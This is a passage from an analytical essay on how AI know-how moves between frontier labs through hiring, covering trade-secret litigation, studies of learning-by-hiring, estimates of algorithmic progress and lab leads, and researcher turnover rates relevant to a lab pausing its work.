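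As xAI found, a plaintiff usually can't demand such records until its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. It then has to say exactly what it thinks the rival stole. Davila put off ruling on all of Apple's requests that relied on the term "Apple Originated Information" because the term was defined too vaguely. A lab would have to describe its own method in detail, normally in a sealed filing, before it could search a rival's logs for it.

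Courts can allow only outside lawyers and independent experts to see sensitive records, so that a lab cannot learn its rival's methods by suing it. Even with that restriction, a judge would probably not order the rival to hand over its entire research history. A request for logs about one method, from six months before the hire to six months after, would be more likely to succeed.

Apple's experience suggests that plaintiffs get hiring records before technical ones. Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reports that Apple got access to OpenAI's recruitment process but not yet to its hardware projects. Interview notes might show that a lab asked for a secret, but a plaintiff would still need the experiment logs to show that the lab used it. The plaintiff would also need to act quickly, since companies routinely delete old records. Davila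 accepted Apple's concern that logs and metadata were at risk.

Logs may still not settle whether someone used a secret. Apple's expert concluded that Liu used a secret Apple file in March 2026, but the defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform. Bot Mutiny's account of the order doesn't make clear whether both could be right, since Liu could have used the file other than with an AI platform. Davila has not yet decided between them.

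### Why court records mislead

Copied files are central to the cases against Ding and Uber and to xAI's case against OpenAI. These cases don't show that most know-how leaves in files, because companies sue when they have evidence, and copying produces more evidence than remembering does.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 departing researchers copy files and another 600 pass on secrets only from memory. Their former employers discover 60% of the first group but only 2% of the second, and sue half of those they discover.

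| | Copied files | Remembered secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who pass on or take secrets | 50 | 600 |
| Discovered | 30 | 12 |
| Sued | 15 | 6 |

Copying would account for 71% of the lawsuits but only 8% of the researchers. Nobody knows the real proportions, or how often cases involving remembered secrets are discovered, because undiscovered cases leave no record.

In July 2026 OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay it $1,041,859.90 in legal fees, arguing that xAI had brought its claim in bad faith. A lab that only suspects a former researcher of revealing secrets would have to consider the risk of paying the other side's fees before suing. Many disputes also end in private settlements, which may reveal little about what the employee knew or what the new employer did with it.

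More lawsuits don't necessarily mean that more know-how is leaking. Mondaq reports that companies filed 1,552 trade-secret cases in US federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than the year before. The cases cover every industry, and the increase could reflect better monitoring software or a greater willingness to sue.

The files in these cases may also matter less than their number suggests. A company can prove that an engineer took 10,000 files without showing that anyone at the new employer opened more than a few. One remembered sentence about which training method works at scale could be more useful to a rival than the files, and would probably never appear in a court filing.

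Court records therefore show that file copying happens and how employers respond, but not how much know-how moves between frontier labs. A better measure would have to include researchers who were never sued, and compare what their new employers achieved with what similar companies achieved without them.

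## How much a company learns from the people it hires

Researchers have attempted this comparison in other industries, using patents, career histories and company accounts. They generally find that companies learn from the people they hire. How much a company learns depends on what it already knows, and a large share of the gain comes from the recruit's own later work.

### Absorptive capacity

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mainly on related knowledge the firm already has. As one example, they cited a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

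Companies develop much of their absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize and use outside knowledge, as a by-product of their own research. Suppose a recruit tells her new lab about a better way to filter training data. Her colleagues will see its value only if they know how well their current filter works. They then need the engineers and chips to implement it.

The same fact is worth more to a lab with more computing power. If a new filter cuts the cost of reaching a given level of performance by 10%, a lab planning a $500 million run saves $50 million, while a start-up planning a $2 million run saves $200,000. The larger lab can also check the claim sooner, because it already has tools for running small experiments and staff who can interpret the results.

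A recruit's knowledge is most useful to a company that is good enough to apply it and hasn't yet discovered it independently. A rival at the frontier could use almost anything the recruit told it but has probably discovered much of it already, while a company far behind would find nearly all of it new but could use only some of it.

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring. New technical staff have to learn the firm's needs and routines, and which colleagues know what. They can learn most of this only on the job. Cohen and Levinthal cited earlier research that found considerable delays before such staff were fully integrated.

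They also described "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to recognise and use new developments there. A lab that paused fully for a long time would run this risk. It could try to catch up afterwards by hiring from its rivals, but its remaining staff would be less able to use what the new people knew. A pause of a few months would probably do little such damage.

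### Engineers who changed employers

Most studies of learning by hiring use patents, because a patent names the inventor and their employer and lists earlier related patents. If an inventor's name appears on one company's patents and later on another's, she has probably changed jobs. If her new employer then cites her old patents more often than before, it has probably made more use of her ideas.

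Almeida and Kogut (1999) used this approach to study the semiconductor industry in different regions. Patent citations suggested that knowledge was more likely to stay in an area where engineers moved more often between local firms. This fits the argument that free movement helped Silicon Valley, but a comparison of regions can't show what a particular company learned from a particular recruit. Knowledge can also spread when engineers in a busy technology district meet at conferences or share suppliers.

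In *Mobility of engineers and cross-border knowledge building* (2001), Song, Almeida and Wu followed individual semiconductor engineers who left American firms for companies in Korea or Taiwan. In their new jobs, the engineers built on their former employers' knowledge more than one would expect by chance. Interviews suggested that they played a significant part in helping Korean and Taiwanese industry catch up.

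*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) found that hiring an engineer was more likely to transfer knowledge when the new employer was less tied to its own established technologies, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and when she worked outside its core business. Another study from 2003 also suggested that hiring is especially useful for exploring technologically distant knowledge, according to *Markets for Inventors* (Palomeras and Melero, 2010).

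A researcher who moves from pretraining at one frontier lab to pretraining at another meets few of these conditions, because her expertise is close to her new colleagues' and she works in the lab's core business. She may still bring valuable details, but the Korean and Taiwanese firms probably had more to gain from each engineer than a rival frontier lab would from her.

### How much of the gain is the recruit's own work

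The most useful numbers come from *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010). Singh and Agrawal took 3,976 patents that inventors had applied for between 1981 and 1990, before moving to another company. They matched each with a patent of the same age and technical class whose inventor had not moved, and counted how often the hiring company cited each.

| Hiring company's citations per patent per year | Before the move | After the move | Change |
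|---|---|---|---|
| Patents by the recruit | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Matched patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

The matched patents show how much citations would have risen anyway, for example because the company had become more interested in that field. Subtracting their increase leaves 0.0246 extra citations a year. Singh and Agrawal's preferred statistical model, which compares each patent with itself over time, gives 0.0283. This is a 202% increase, so the company cited the recruit's patents about three times as often as before. The journal version (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) reports a 219% increase.

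The hiring company went from citing a given patent about once every 70 years to about once every 25. These rates are low because they count only one company's citations of one patent. Even when such a low rate triples, the recruit's old ideas can remain a small part of what the company does.

The table also shows that, before the move, companies already cited their future recruits' patents nearly three times as often as the matched patents. They evidently tended to recruit people whose work they already used. A study that counted only citations made after the move would therefore have overstated the effect of hiring.

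Singh and Agrawal separated the citations by who had made them, using a more closely matched sample of 2,543 recruits' patents. The recruit herself accounted for 46% of the increase, people who had worked with her on earlier patents for 22%, and everyone else at the company for the remaining 32%. Her share of the company's citations of her old patents fell slowly, staying above a third for at least eight years.

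Singh and Agrawal conclude that companies often hire someone to keep developing her own ideas, and that colleagues learn less from her than earlier research had assumed. This gives the recruit a strong bargaining position, because the company would lose much of the benefit if she left. However, a patented invention may be harder for colleagues to take up than facts remembered from a training recipe. One researcher can tell a whole team which data mix worked best, so that sort of know-how might spread more widely within a lab than Singh and Agrawal's findings suggest.

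Even this study can't prove that hiring caused the increase. A company that decides to enter a field might hire a specialist and start using her published ideas in the same year, both as a result of that decision. In their closely matched sample, Singh and Agrawal found no rise in citations just before the move, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

They also warn that their estimate applies only to people companies chose to recruit. If companies first hire the inventors whose ideas they most want, the next person they hire will probably bring less. During a pause, some researchers would leave because their work had stopped, including people no rival had tried hard to recruit. Each might transfer less know-how than the inventors in the study did.

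### What patent citations can measure

Patent records are dated and cover thousands of people over decades, so researchers can compare the years before and after someone changes employers. Citations are a rough measure of where ideas came from, because patent examiners add many of them and companies include others to avoid lawsuits. Singh and Agrawal accept these problems but point to evidence that citations match actual knowledge flows fairly well in large samples.

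Patent citations are a much poorer guide to the secret know-how that frontier labs could gain from one another than to the use of public knowledge. A patent is public, so a company can read it without hiring the inventor. A rise in citations after she arrives shows that her presence made public knowledge easier to use or drew attention to it, but not that she revealed anything secret. If she did, her new employer would have a good reason to leave it out of a patent application.

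Patents also leave out negative know-how, since nobody applies for a patent on a method that failed. They appear too slowly to capture an idea that gives a lab an advantage for only a few months. Singh and Agrawal often could not tell even the year in which an inventor had moved.

The study also excludes anyone who stopped patenting after changing jobs. A recruit who became a manager and spent all her time teaching colleagues what she knew would not appear in the sample. This could make the study understate how much companies learn, though excluding people who moved and passed on nothing could have the opposite effect.

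Some knowledge may also flow back to the firm an employee leaves. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, found that a semiconductor firm that loses an employee can learn from the company she joins, for example because she stays in touch with former colleagues. A lab that pauses might learn a little about its rivals this way, but it would be unwise to count on much, because its former staff would owe their new employers the same duties of confidence they owed the lab.

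### Star analysts who changed banks

*Can They Take It with Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) examines whether people perform as well after they change employers. It covers stock analysts at American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Every year, the magazine *Institutional Investor* polled fund managers to rank the best analysts in each industry, so the study could follow individual stars from one bank to another.

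Star analysts who changed banks performed worse immediately, and on average the decline lasted at least five years. This happened even though an analyst's knowledge seems very portable, since she follows the same companies after she moves and can usually keep talking to the same clients. How far and how long the stars' performance declined depended on where they went and whom they took with them.

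| Type of move | What happened to the star's performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with weaker research capabilities | One of the steepest declines |
| To a bank with similar capabilities | A decline that lasted two years |
| To a bank with stronger capabilities | No significant decline |
| Alone | One of the steepest declines |
| With other members of her team | No significant decline |

These results suggest that a star's performance depends partly on her bank and team. She may have relied on junior analysts who prepared her forecasts, a sales force that promoted her reports and colleagues who knew her habits. When she moves with her team, she keeps some of this support.

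A frontier lab that hires a rival's best researcher might likewise be disappointed by her first year. It might also get more from five people who had worked together than from five equally good people from different teams. A whole team resigning together because of a pause would therefore be more worrying than the same number of people leaving separately.

The comparison has limits. Fund managers' votes measure an analyst's reputation as well as the quality of her work, so a star could lose votes simply because her new bank had fewer clients. Top-ranked analysts have often just had an unusually good year, and many would have done worse afterwards even if they had not moved. The study partly allowed for this by comparing stars who moved with stars who stayed.

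More importantly, Groysberg and his colleagues measured how well the stars performed, not what their new colleagues learned. A researcher could have a poor first year at a new lab and still tell her colleagues there which thirty changes her old lab had tried without success. The study is therefore a reason to expect skill to transfer imperfectly, but it provides little evidence of how much remembered facts are worth.

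### Two studies of AI workers

Two recent papers use career histories from Revelio Labs, which compiles them from online professional profiles. Both identify AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning".

*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) studied 3,502 American public companies from 2010 to 2023. For each company, it calculated the average share of AI workers at the firms from which the company had hired AI workers in the previous five years. It then tested whether companies that hired from more AI-intensive firms had higher sales, after accounting for their capital, materials and staff.

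Companies that hired from firms with a larger share of AI workers had slightly higher sales. The estimate of 0.005 means that if the average share of AI workers at the source firms doubled, sales would be about 0.35% higher. When Wang and colleagues also accounted for the hiring of other IT staff, the estimate fell to 0.002, or about 0.14% higher sales for the same doubling.

They nevertheless describe the benefit from AI hiring as two to three times that from ordinary IT hiring, after adjusting for each group's share of workers. Earlier studies put the IT effect at 2–3%, with IT staff making up about 2% of workers. The AI effect is 0.5%, but AI staff make up only about 0.2% of workers, so the effect per head is larger. However, the comparison mixes different studies and periods.

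Wang and colleagues also report that companies gained mainly when they hired from firms with flat management structures. They measure flatness as the number of employees per management level, so a very large company can score as flatter than a small one with the same number of levels. The result may therefore partly reflect the benefits of hiring from big firms.

The study can't clearly separate learning from the tendency of good companies to attract good people. It mostly compares different companies in the same industry, and a well-run company might both sell more and find it easier to recruit from AI-intensive firms. Wang and colleagues tried to address this using differences in how strictly states enforce noncompetes, which affect hiring for reasons outside the company's control. But they weighted these differences by where each company's recruits came from, which depends on whom the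 company chose to hire.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It scores each company using PageRank, so a company scores highly if it hires AI workers from companies that themselves score highly.

A company whose score rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, had an enterprise value about 2.3% higher the following year. Enterprise value is roughly what it would cost to buy the whole company, including its debts. The estimate compares each of 3,329 firms with itself over time, so it doesn't simply reflect some companies always being better. It also adjusts for each firm's assets and its numbers of AI workers and other staff.

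Li and colleagues then matched each firm whose position had improved sharply with a similar firm whose position had not. The 136 improving firms for which they had valuations were afterwards worth about 10% more than their matches, with a wide 95% range of about 1% to 21%. Earnings did not clearly improve in this comparison.

The gap between valuations and earnings has more than one possible explanation. Companies may need years to turn new knowledge into profit, while investors pay for the expected profit in advance. Alternatively, investors and AI workers may both be attracted to companies that already have good prospects. Li and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility and say that financial results do not directly measure knowledge transfer.

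Neither paper is much of a guide to moves between frontier labs. The average company in Wang and colleagues' data had only 16 AI workers, and many of them probably applied existing methods to tasks such as recommending products. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private during the periods studied, so the papers, which sampled listed companies, don't measure what those labs gained by hiring. Li and colleagues' data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

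A better test would need departures unrelated to how attractive the new employer was. Singh and Agrawal suggest looking at people who move because their workplace has closed. A pause at one lab could create a similar natural experiment, but its rivals' progress would depend on so many other things that the effect might still be hard to see.

### Deals that bought a licence together with staff

Companies have sometimes hired another company's AI staff and paid to use its technology in a single deal. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection, a start-up that trained its own language models, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and some of the research staff of Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool. Neither Microsoft nor Google acquired the company it hired from.

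| | Microsoft and Inflection | Google and Windsurf |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | About $650 million | About $2.4 billion |
| People hired | Most of about 70 | About 40 |
| Payment per person hired | At least $9 million | About $60 million |

These sums suggest that a group of experienced AI staff, with the right to use their old technology, can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a large company. They don't reveal the price of know-how alone, because each payment bought several other things:

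- Both buyers obtained a licence, which let them use existing code and models without fear of a trade-secret suit.
- Both hired people for the work they would do in future, much of which would have little to do with their old employer's secrets.
- Some of the money compensated investors, who would otherwise have been left owning a start-up without its leaders.
- Google also kept Windsurf's leaders away from OpenAI, which had been trying to buy the company for about $3 billion.

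The payment per person is also a poor way to compare the deals. About half of Google's $2.4 billion reportedly went towards pay for the people it hired, whereas Microsoft paid Inflection's former staff separately. If the price mainly reflected knowledge of how to train models, Inflection's staff would probably have cost more, since Windsurf was best known for its coding tool. Competition for AI staff had become much fiercer by 2025. Wang and colleagues cite press reports that Meta offered some leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million that year, in offers that did not involve a licence.

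A price also doesn't set an upper limit on the value of what the buyer learned. Google presumably thought the whole package was worth at least $2.4 billion, but it could have been worth far more. Or Google may have overpaid, as companies sometimes do when they fear losing people to a competitor.

One part of the Inflection deal comes closer to a price for letting staff leave with what they know. About $30 million of the $650 million was reportedly paid for Inflection's agreement not to take legal action over the hiring, which is a little over $400,000 per employee. This is probably far below the value of their know-how. Inflection was based in California, where it had little power to stop its staff from leaving, and the two companies could have divided the total between the licence and this agreement however they liked.

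A lab that paused would be in a weaker position than either start-up if its researchers left one at a time. Rivals that avoided the lab's trade secrets would owe it nothing for hiring them. But the rivals would get no licence to the lab's code or models, so they could lawfully use only part of what Microsoft and Google had paid for.

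## How long a lab's know-how stays ahead of its rivals

A new hire's knowledge is worth little to a rival that would have found the same things a week later. Its value depends on her former lab's lead, which is the number of months the rival would need to reach the lab's current know-how without help from that lab's staff.

### From months to computing power

Suppose that each year, better training methods let a lab get the same result with only 1/r as much computing power as the year before. A lab whose methods are g months ahead of a rival's then needs only 1/r^(g/12) as much computing power as the rival to get the same result.

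For a lead of four months, g/12 is one third, so the factor is the cube root of r. That is about 1.4 if methods improve threefold a year and 1.8 if they improve sixfold. To match a model that cost the leader $100 million in computing power, a rival four months behind would have to spend roughly $140 million in the first case and $180 million in the second.

The formula can also convert an efficiency gain into months saved. If a recruit makes her new lab's training 1.4 times as efficient, she saves it the time it would have needed to reach that efficiency alone, which is 3.7 months if r is 3 and 2.3 months if r is 6. When progress is faster, each month of lead gives a larger efficiency advantage, but rivals can also close any given gap sooner.

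All this assumes that a rival improves steadily and along the same path as the leader. Labs sometimes make large discoveries suddenly, and two labs may each be ahead in different areas.

### Why estimates of r differ

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and covers 2012 to 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments on small models and got a lower rate for the same years in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

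Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimates how much less computing power later models needed to reach the same level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a still higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews most of this work and gives a personal best guess of 10× per year, with a warning that the guess might change from one day to the next.

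| Estimate | What it covers | r, with range | Value of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.3 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5–64) | 1.4 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6 (2–50) | 1.8 times |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 (2–50) | 2.2 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 20 (2–200) | 2.7 times |

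Unlike the other figures, the highest one, from MIRI, measures catch-up, meaning how much less computing power later models need to match a score already reached. Followers have an easier task than leaders because they know the result is possible and can train on the outputs of stronger models. Progress at the frontier is much harder to measure, because that requires knowing what old methods would have achieved with today's chips, and nobody ran that experiment.

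The data are also thin. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used, so each trend line rests on a handful of models. MIRI's yearly factor ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, depending on the level of capability. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were driven by two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had supposedly used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. When the analysis was rerun without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that objection and agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up, though he still thinks MIRI's method overstates it.

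*Algorithmic progress in language models* has a different weakness. Its statistical model assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given time, which makes it an awkward basis for calculating what a lead is worth. A researcher who worked on the study, and who wrote Epoch AI's review, now calls this assumption clearly false. A critic has argued that correcting it could make the estimated rate of progress much faster or as much as nine times slower.

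Some of the measured improvement may come from using existing ideas at larger scale rather than from new ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared modern transformers with the LSTM, the design they replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computing power to reach one level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. Its advantage grew with scale, so labs got more out of the same invention each time they bought more chips.

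Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023 and attributed 88% of the improvement they could explain (on a logarithmic scale) to two published changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Every frontier lab has long used both. To the extent that r reflects old public ideas running on more chips, a rival with enough chips already has the benefit, so four months of secret know-how is worth less than the formula gives.

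Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used tiny models, and their conclusion depends on extending the trend by about five orders of magnitude in computing power. They did not test better data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for much of the recent progress, or the reinforcement learning that labs have relied on since 2023. Labs seldom reveal their data mixes, so if Epoch AI is right, secret know-how matters more than these results suggest.

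Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three well-known figures of roughly threefold a year. Two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one, so they do not confirm each other.

For rivals already at the frontier, a value between 3 and 6 seems reasonable. Higher catch-up rates depend partly on imitating a leader's models, which does not help a lab overtake that leader.

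### How close the leading labs are

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, seventeen models took first place and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

A lab can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models, because it often replaces its own leading model with a newer one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI.

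Another way to measure the gap is to take a lab's new model and see how much earlier a competitor released one that scored higher. Epoch AI's scores from mid-2026 give very different delays for four labs.

| New model | Release date | Score | Earlier model with a higher score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 155.1 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6) | 2 weeks |
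| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3) | 7 weeks |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7) | 4 months |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April 2026 | 148.9 | OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) | 8 months |

These delays are rough, because the first three depend on differences of half a point or less, while Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model spans about ten points. But they fit with a late 2025 finding by Ho and colleagues that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the researchers' own scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is a little over four months of progress.

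Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI calculated from models since September 2024, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the frontier may have risen faster than usual in early 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven months.

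### Why a gap in scores is not a gap in know-how

A lab with worse methods can match a rival's score by using more chips. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with about a fifth as much computing power as xAI used for Grok 4. By the formula, a fivefold advantage in efficiency equals a lead of about 18 months if r is 3, or 11 months if r is 6. OpenAI's methods may therefore have been a year ahead of xAI's when their models' scores were almost level. But Epoch AI labels its figures for both models speculative, so the true advantage could be much smaller.

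Scores also depend on when companies choose to release their models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release. Anthropic's researchers must have known how to build that model even earlier. A researcher who resigns may know about methods that will not affect any public score for months.

Two labs whose models have the same overall score can each know things that the other doesn't. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their general capability predicted and worse on a test that used images. Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies specialise. If they do, a coding specialist who left Anthropic for Google might bring several months' worth of know-how, and so might an image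 specialist who moved the other way.

Developers can also tune a model to the tests themselves. That raises its score without giving the lab any method worth copying.

### Other ways that rivals learn

Rival labs would learn a good deal about each other's methods even if nobody changed jobs, and a new hire adds little by bringing know-how that the new employer would soon have learned anyway.

Published papers used to reveal most advances. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. Other developers still publish theirs. DeepSeek, for example, released a detailed technical report on its V3 model. A recruit who knows only published techniques adds almost nothing to a rival's know-how, unless she also knows which of them her old lab found worthwhile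 at full scale.

Open-weight releases let a competitor inspect a model's design and test it freely. They usually reveal much less about the training data and nothing about failed experiments. They also tend to lag behind a company's best work. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scored more than 9 points higher. Someone who had worked on GPT-5 could have told a rival far more than the rival could learn from gpt-oss-120b.

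Rivals can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the larger model's capability with about 3% of the computing power. Epoch AI thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, but says it doesn't account for all of Chinese labs' progress in catching up.

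A lab that is behind can use distillation to copy a stronger model's results without learning some of the methods that produced them. But a lab that wants to pass the leader has no stronger model to copy, so it still has to know how to produce such results itself. A post-training specialist from the leading lab could help with that.

Labs also share suppliers. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which sells training data, has had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Some of that money buys simulated tasks that models practise on during reinforcement learning. A supplier that builds them for several labs can see what each lab wants its models to learn. The spending indicates how large this channel could be, but it is no evidence that suppliers have passed anything on. A data specialist who leaves a lab would know what the lab requested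 and also whether the data helped.

Theft could copy almost everything a departing employee could put into words, in more detail than she would remember, but even a thief with every document would lack the skill of the people who wrote them. Abiri cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its AI development. That case is now old. It is hard to say how common such thefts are because victims may not notice them.

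Rivals also find many methods independently. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes University of Chicago research finding that the most important advances historically needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. If that remains true, a lead should last longer against a start-up than against another frontier lab, which has the computing power to run the same experiments.

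The other channels convey the least about recent unpublished results, failed approaches, and practical skill, so a hire who brings these adds to what a rival would learn anyway. If she instead brings a technique that appears in a paper two months later, her new lab gets it only two months sooner.

### Whether secrets last

Aschenbrenner argues that algorithmic secrets could decide the competition between the United States and China. He writes that stealing them would be worth as much to China as at least ten times as many chips. He expects American labs to be years ahead by default, with an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much computing power, as long as they stop their secrets from leaking.

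He thought they were doing almost nothing to stop it. He said thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, there were hardly any background checks, and researchers talked freely at San Francisco parties. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

But he also wrote, "I think these secrets are defensible." He argued that only a few dozen people at a lab need to know exactly how a breakthrough works, so the lab could vet them, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely. He compared labs with quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade. People had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out such a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. The comparison is less reassuring for a lab in California,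 because many trading firms use long noncompetes, which the state generally doesn't enforce.

Aschenbrenner gives a historical example of how much a single secret can matter. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. The Germans had no published result to check this against, so they chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake.

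Abiri takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that governments should not drop safety rules to win an AI race, because the lasting lead they expect does not exist. In his view, know-how spreads through open releases, security breaches and job changes, regardless of contract terms.

His main evidence is how quickly Chinese models caught up. On a popular site where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. The exam result exaggerates the change, because models that get nearly every question right can't differ much in score. Epoch AI's broader index still shows a gap of months.

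Aschenbrenner and Abiri differ on how large an advantage secrets give. Aschenbrenner assumed that methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. At that rate, an advantage of 10 to 100 times equals a lead of two to four years. Since 2023, the American lead over China has averaged seven months, which at the same rate equals an advantage of about 2 times. So far, leads have been much closer to the length Abiri describes.

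Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because the secrets leaked, as he predicted. Abiri could say that the gap would have closed anyway. Settling this would require knowing how Chinese labs learned each method. Better security could have preserved a longer lead if they mostly copied secrets, but guarding researchers more closely would have made little difference if they mostly found the methods themselves or distilled American models.

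They also disagree about who holds the important knowledge. Abiri cites a survey in which a third of workers with AI skills and one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. The survey covers far more people than frontier researchers, who may move less often. But if 50 people knew the details of a breakthrough and only one in ten left each year, five would still take it out of the lab in the first year. Restricting access to a few dozen staff would therefore slow the spread without stopping it.

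Aschenbrenner worries mainly about secrets that someone could explain in a short conversation, while Abiri emphasises tacit expertise. Strict access limits can protect those secrets quite well, because fewer researchers learn them. The limits do much less to protect tacit expertise, because researchers need it to do their jobs.

Both writers are mostly concerned with China. A researcher who moves from one San Francisco lab to another doesn't have to emigrate or deal with export controls. Aschenbrenner's proposals to vet staff and threaten leakers with prison would do little to stop her from lawfully using her skill for her new employer.

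## How many more people would leave a lab that pauses

Researchers already move between San Francisco's labs all the time, so some of those who leave during a pause would have left anyway. Excess departures are the departures that the pause causes. If 150 of a lab's 1,000 researchers leave in an ordinary year and 200 leave in a year when it pauses, the pause has caused 50 excess departures.

Nobody can observe how many people would have left a paused lab without the pause, so an estimate has to rely on turnover in earlier years or at similar labs. The estimate also depends on the period it covers. If a pause leads a researcher to leave this autumn instead of next spring, she counts as an extra departure over six months but not over two years, although her new employer still gets what she knows half a year sooner.

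### How often researchers leave now

Two companies have produced the most useful figures. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. People write these profiles themselves and don't always keep them up to date. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies to count how many people each company hired for every one who left. It shared the results with Nolan (2026), who reported them in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

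| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied loss per year | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 in mid-2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta (whole company for SignalFire) | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |
| xAI | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The implied yearly loss assumes that the same share of the group leaves in each of the two years. SignalFire left out xAI because the company had not existed for the whole period. xAI's lawsuit describes eight departures, but they cannot be used to estimate its yearly loss because xAI chose which ones to mention.

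Both companies benefit from publicity for their data, and SignalFire uses its database to help the start-ups it invests in build their teams. Its retention figures are also too broad, because they cover all employees, including sales staff and lawyers who know nothing about training models. And they are old. The people in the sample joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the two years over which their retention was measured ended before Meta began making its enormous offers in the summer of 2025.

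SignalFire (2026) put yearly attrition among engineers at about 9% across twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, but did not update the figures above. Frontier labs may lose engineers faster than these companies do, though the two reports count different groups of people.

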